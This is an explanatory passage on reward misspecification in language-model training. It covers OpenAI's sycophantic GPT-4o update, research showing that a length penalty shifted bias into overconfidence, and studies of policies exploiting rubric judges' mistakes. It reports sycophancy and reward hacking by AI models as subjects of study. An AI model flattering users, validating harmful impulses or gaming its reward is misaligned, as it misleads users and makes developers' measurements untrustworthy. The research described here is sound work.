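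### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

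OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and helpfulness. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

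That makes user feedback a likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Training the same model with and without the new signal would have shown the signal's effect, but the account includes no results from such a comparison.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive results from users. The user trial was a weak safeguard against flattery because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

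Agreeing with a user can change the substance of an answer, so it isn't purely a surface feature. The episode still fits the argument, because people approved of something that did not always help them and training produced more of it. New feedback of the same kind would probably have continued the trend. In response, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and allowed problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch.

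### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth and colleagues show that correcting one bias in a reward and training again can create a different problem, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, then tested the resulting policies.

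| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At its highest level, it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on open questions, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so training against the reward model alone did not cause these changes.

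Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty trained the model to sound more confident. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make an answer longer, so cutting them would avoid part of the penalty. Cutting them might also raise the original reward, because other studies have found that reward models score confident answers more highly.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The researchers did not measure whether the policy had come to depend more on the reward model's preference for confidence. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is 29 to 52 percent, and the results at the middle penalty could be due to chance.

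A developer who tested only the corrected reward model might not notice any of this. The usual tests check whether the reward model correctly ranks a fixed set of responses, often from other language models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and β is 1. A correction removes length from the reward. Three developers each use the corrected reward to train a different policy. Before training, the policies' responses differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality.

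| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length with confidence | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation of length with quality | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the correction on confidence | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of the correction on quality | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correction works for policy A. It overcorrects for policy C, whose longer responses were better, so rewarding length had helped. Policy B's longer responses were also less confident, so rewarding length had kept its confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise while quality falls. All three developers have the same reward model, correction and test set, so they get the same test results.

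The proof shows that fixed tests can't guarantee success, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on the RewardBench test correlated at 0.61 with the quality of the policies after reinforcement learning. A developer still needs to train policies with and without the correction, then compare their quality and other features. This comparison requires a trustworthy measure of quality and rules out only the side effects that the developer measures.

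Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like these, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Twelve found that the trained policies improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. In the other five, quality fell in at least one setting. This standard was new, so it isn't surprising that earlier work didn't meet it, and some of the corrections may have worked well.

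Two of the five count as failures because of new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. The first, a published length correction, cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of responses. But it slightly increased the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that are compared with each other during training. The second, probe nulling, which three of the same researchers had helped to devise, improved the selected responses for four reward models and made them worse for a fifth.

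The warning flags on essay scorers have a similar weakness. A flag that catches BABEL's nonsense does not stop a student from padding an essay in some other way, and even a flag with a perfect record on existing essays may miss what coached students write next. But a flag sends the essay to a person without changing the scores of other essays, so it is less likely than a length penalty to cause new errors. Developers could also have people read suspicious responses, though a training run produces so many that people could read only a sample.

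### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have also begun to replace the single score from a reward model with a rubric. Each prompt gets its own list of weighted criteria, such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care". A model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight available. Training then works much as it does with a reward model.

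Scoring responses against written criteria lets a developer see why a response scored well. But, as with a weighted sum of essay features, many minor points can outweigh one important omission. Suppose emergency advice is worth 5 points and ten minor pieces of advice are worth 1 point each. A response with the emergency advice and three minor pieces scores 8 out of 15, while a response with all ten minor pieces but no emergency advice scores 10.

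The policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members rejected.

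With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The same judge had agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones when it scored the untrained model's responses, so agreement on ordinary responses was a poor guide to what would happen under training, as it had been for e-rater. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upwards.

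Both judges made much the same mistakes. They sometimes gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. They also sometimes accepted a point that the response only implied, or a related idea in place of the required one. A policy can therefore earn credit for mentioning a relevant topic even if it doesn't make the required point.

A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's medical responses before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

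The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on its being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something and slightly fewer of those for being correct or avoiding faults. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers ran each training configuration only once and did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

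*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, that adding up the criteria lets easy ones make up for an important one. The researchers trained a model on medical questions, and its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether a response got the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's responses were about four times as long. In one, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

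Cutting the responses by 42 percent didn't change the second score, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored that score only when the model had stopped learning. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

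When the same criteria were grouped so that a response earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, the model recovered about a third of the lost score. When each group also had a condition that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed rubrics. This supports the researchers' explanation but leaves much of the decline unexplained, since the model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria before training. A model judge applied those criteria, so doctors might have scored the responses differently.

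Adding up the criteria without grouping them worked much better on some other tasks. When the researchers trained models this way on writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's responses almost every time. The judges also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though by a smaller margin, and disagreed sharply with each other in science. Extra material may do more harm in an urgent medical answer than in a story, so results on one task don't reliably predict results on another. The judges themselves may also have rewarded surface features, which would make the gains in writing look larger than they were.

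Three other papers from 2026 propose changes to the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* revises the criteria in response to mistakes in the policy's answers, much as fresh labels update a reward model. Revising the criteria can penalise a fault missing from the original rubric if the reviser notices it, whereas removing criteria at random can't.
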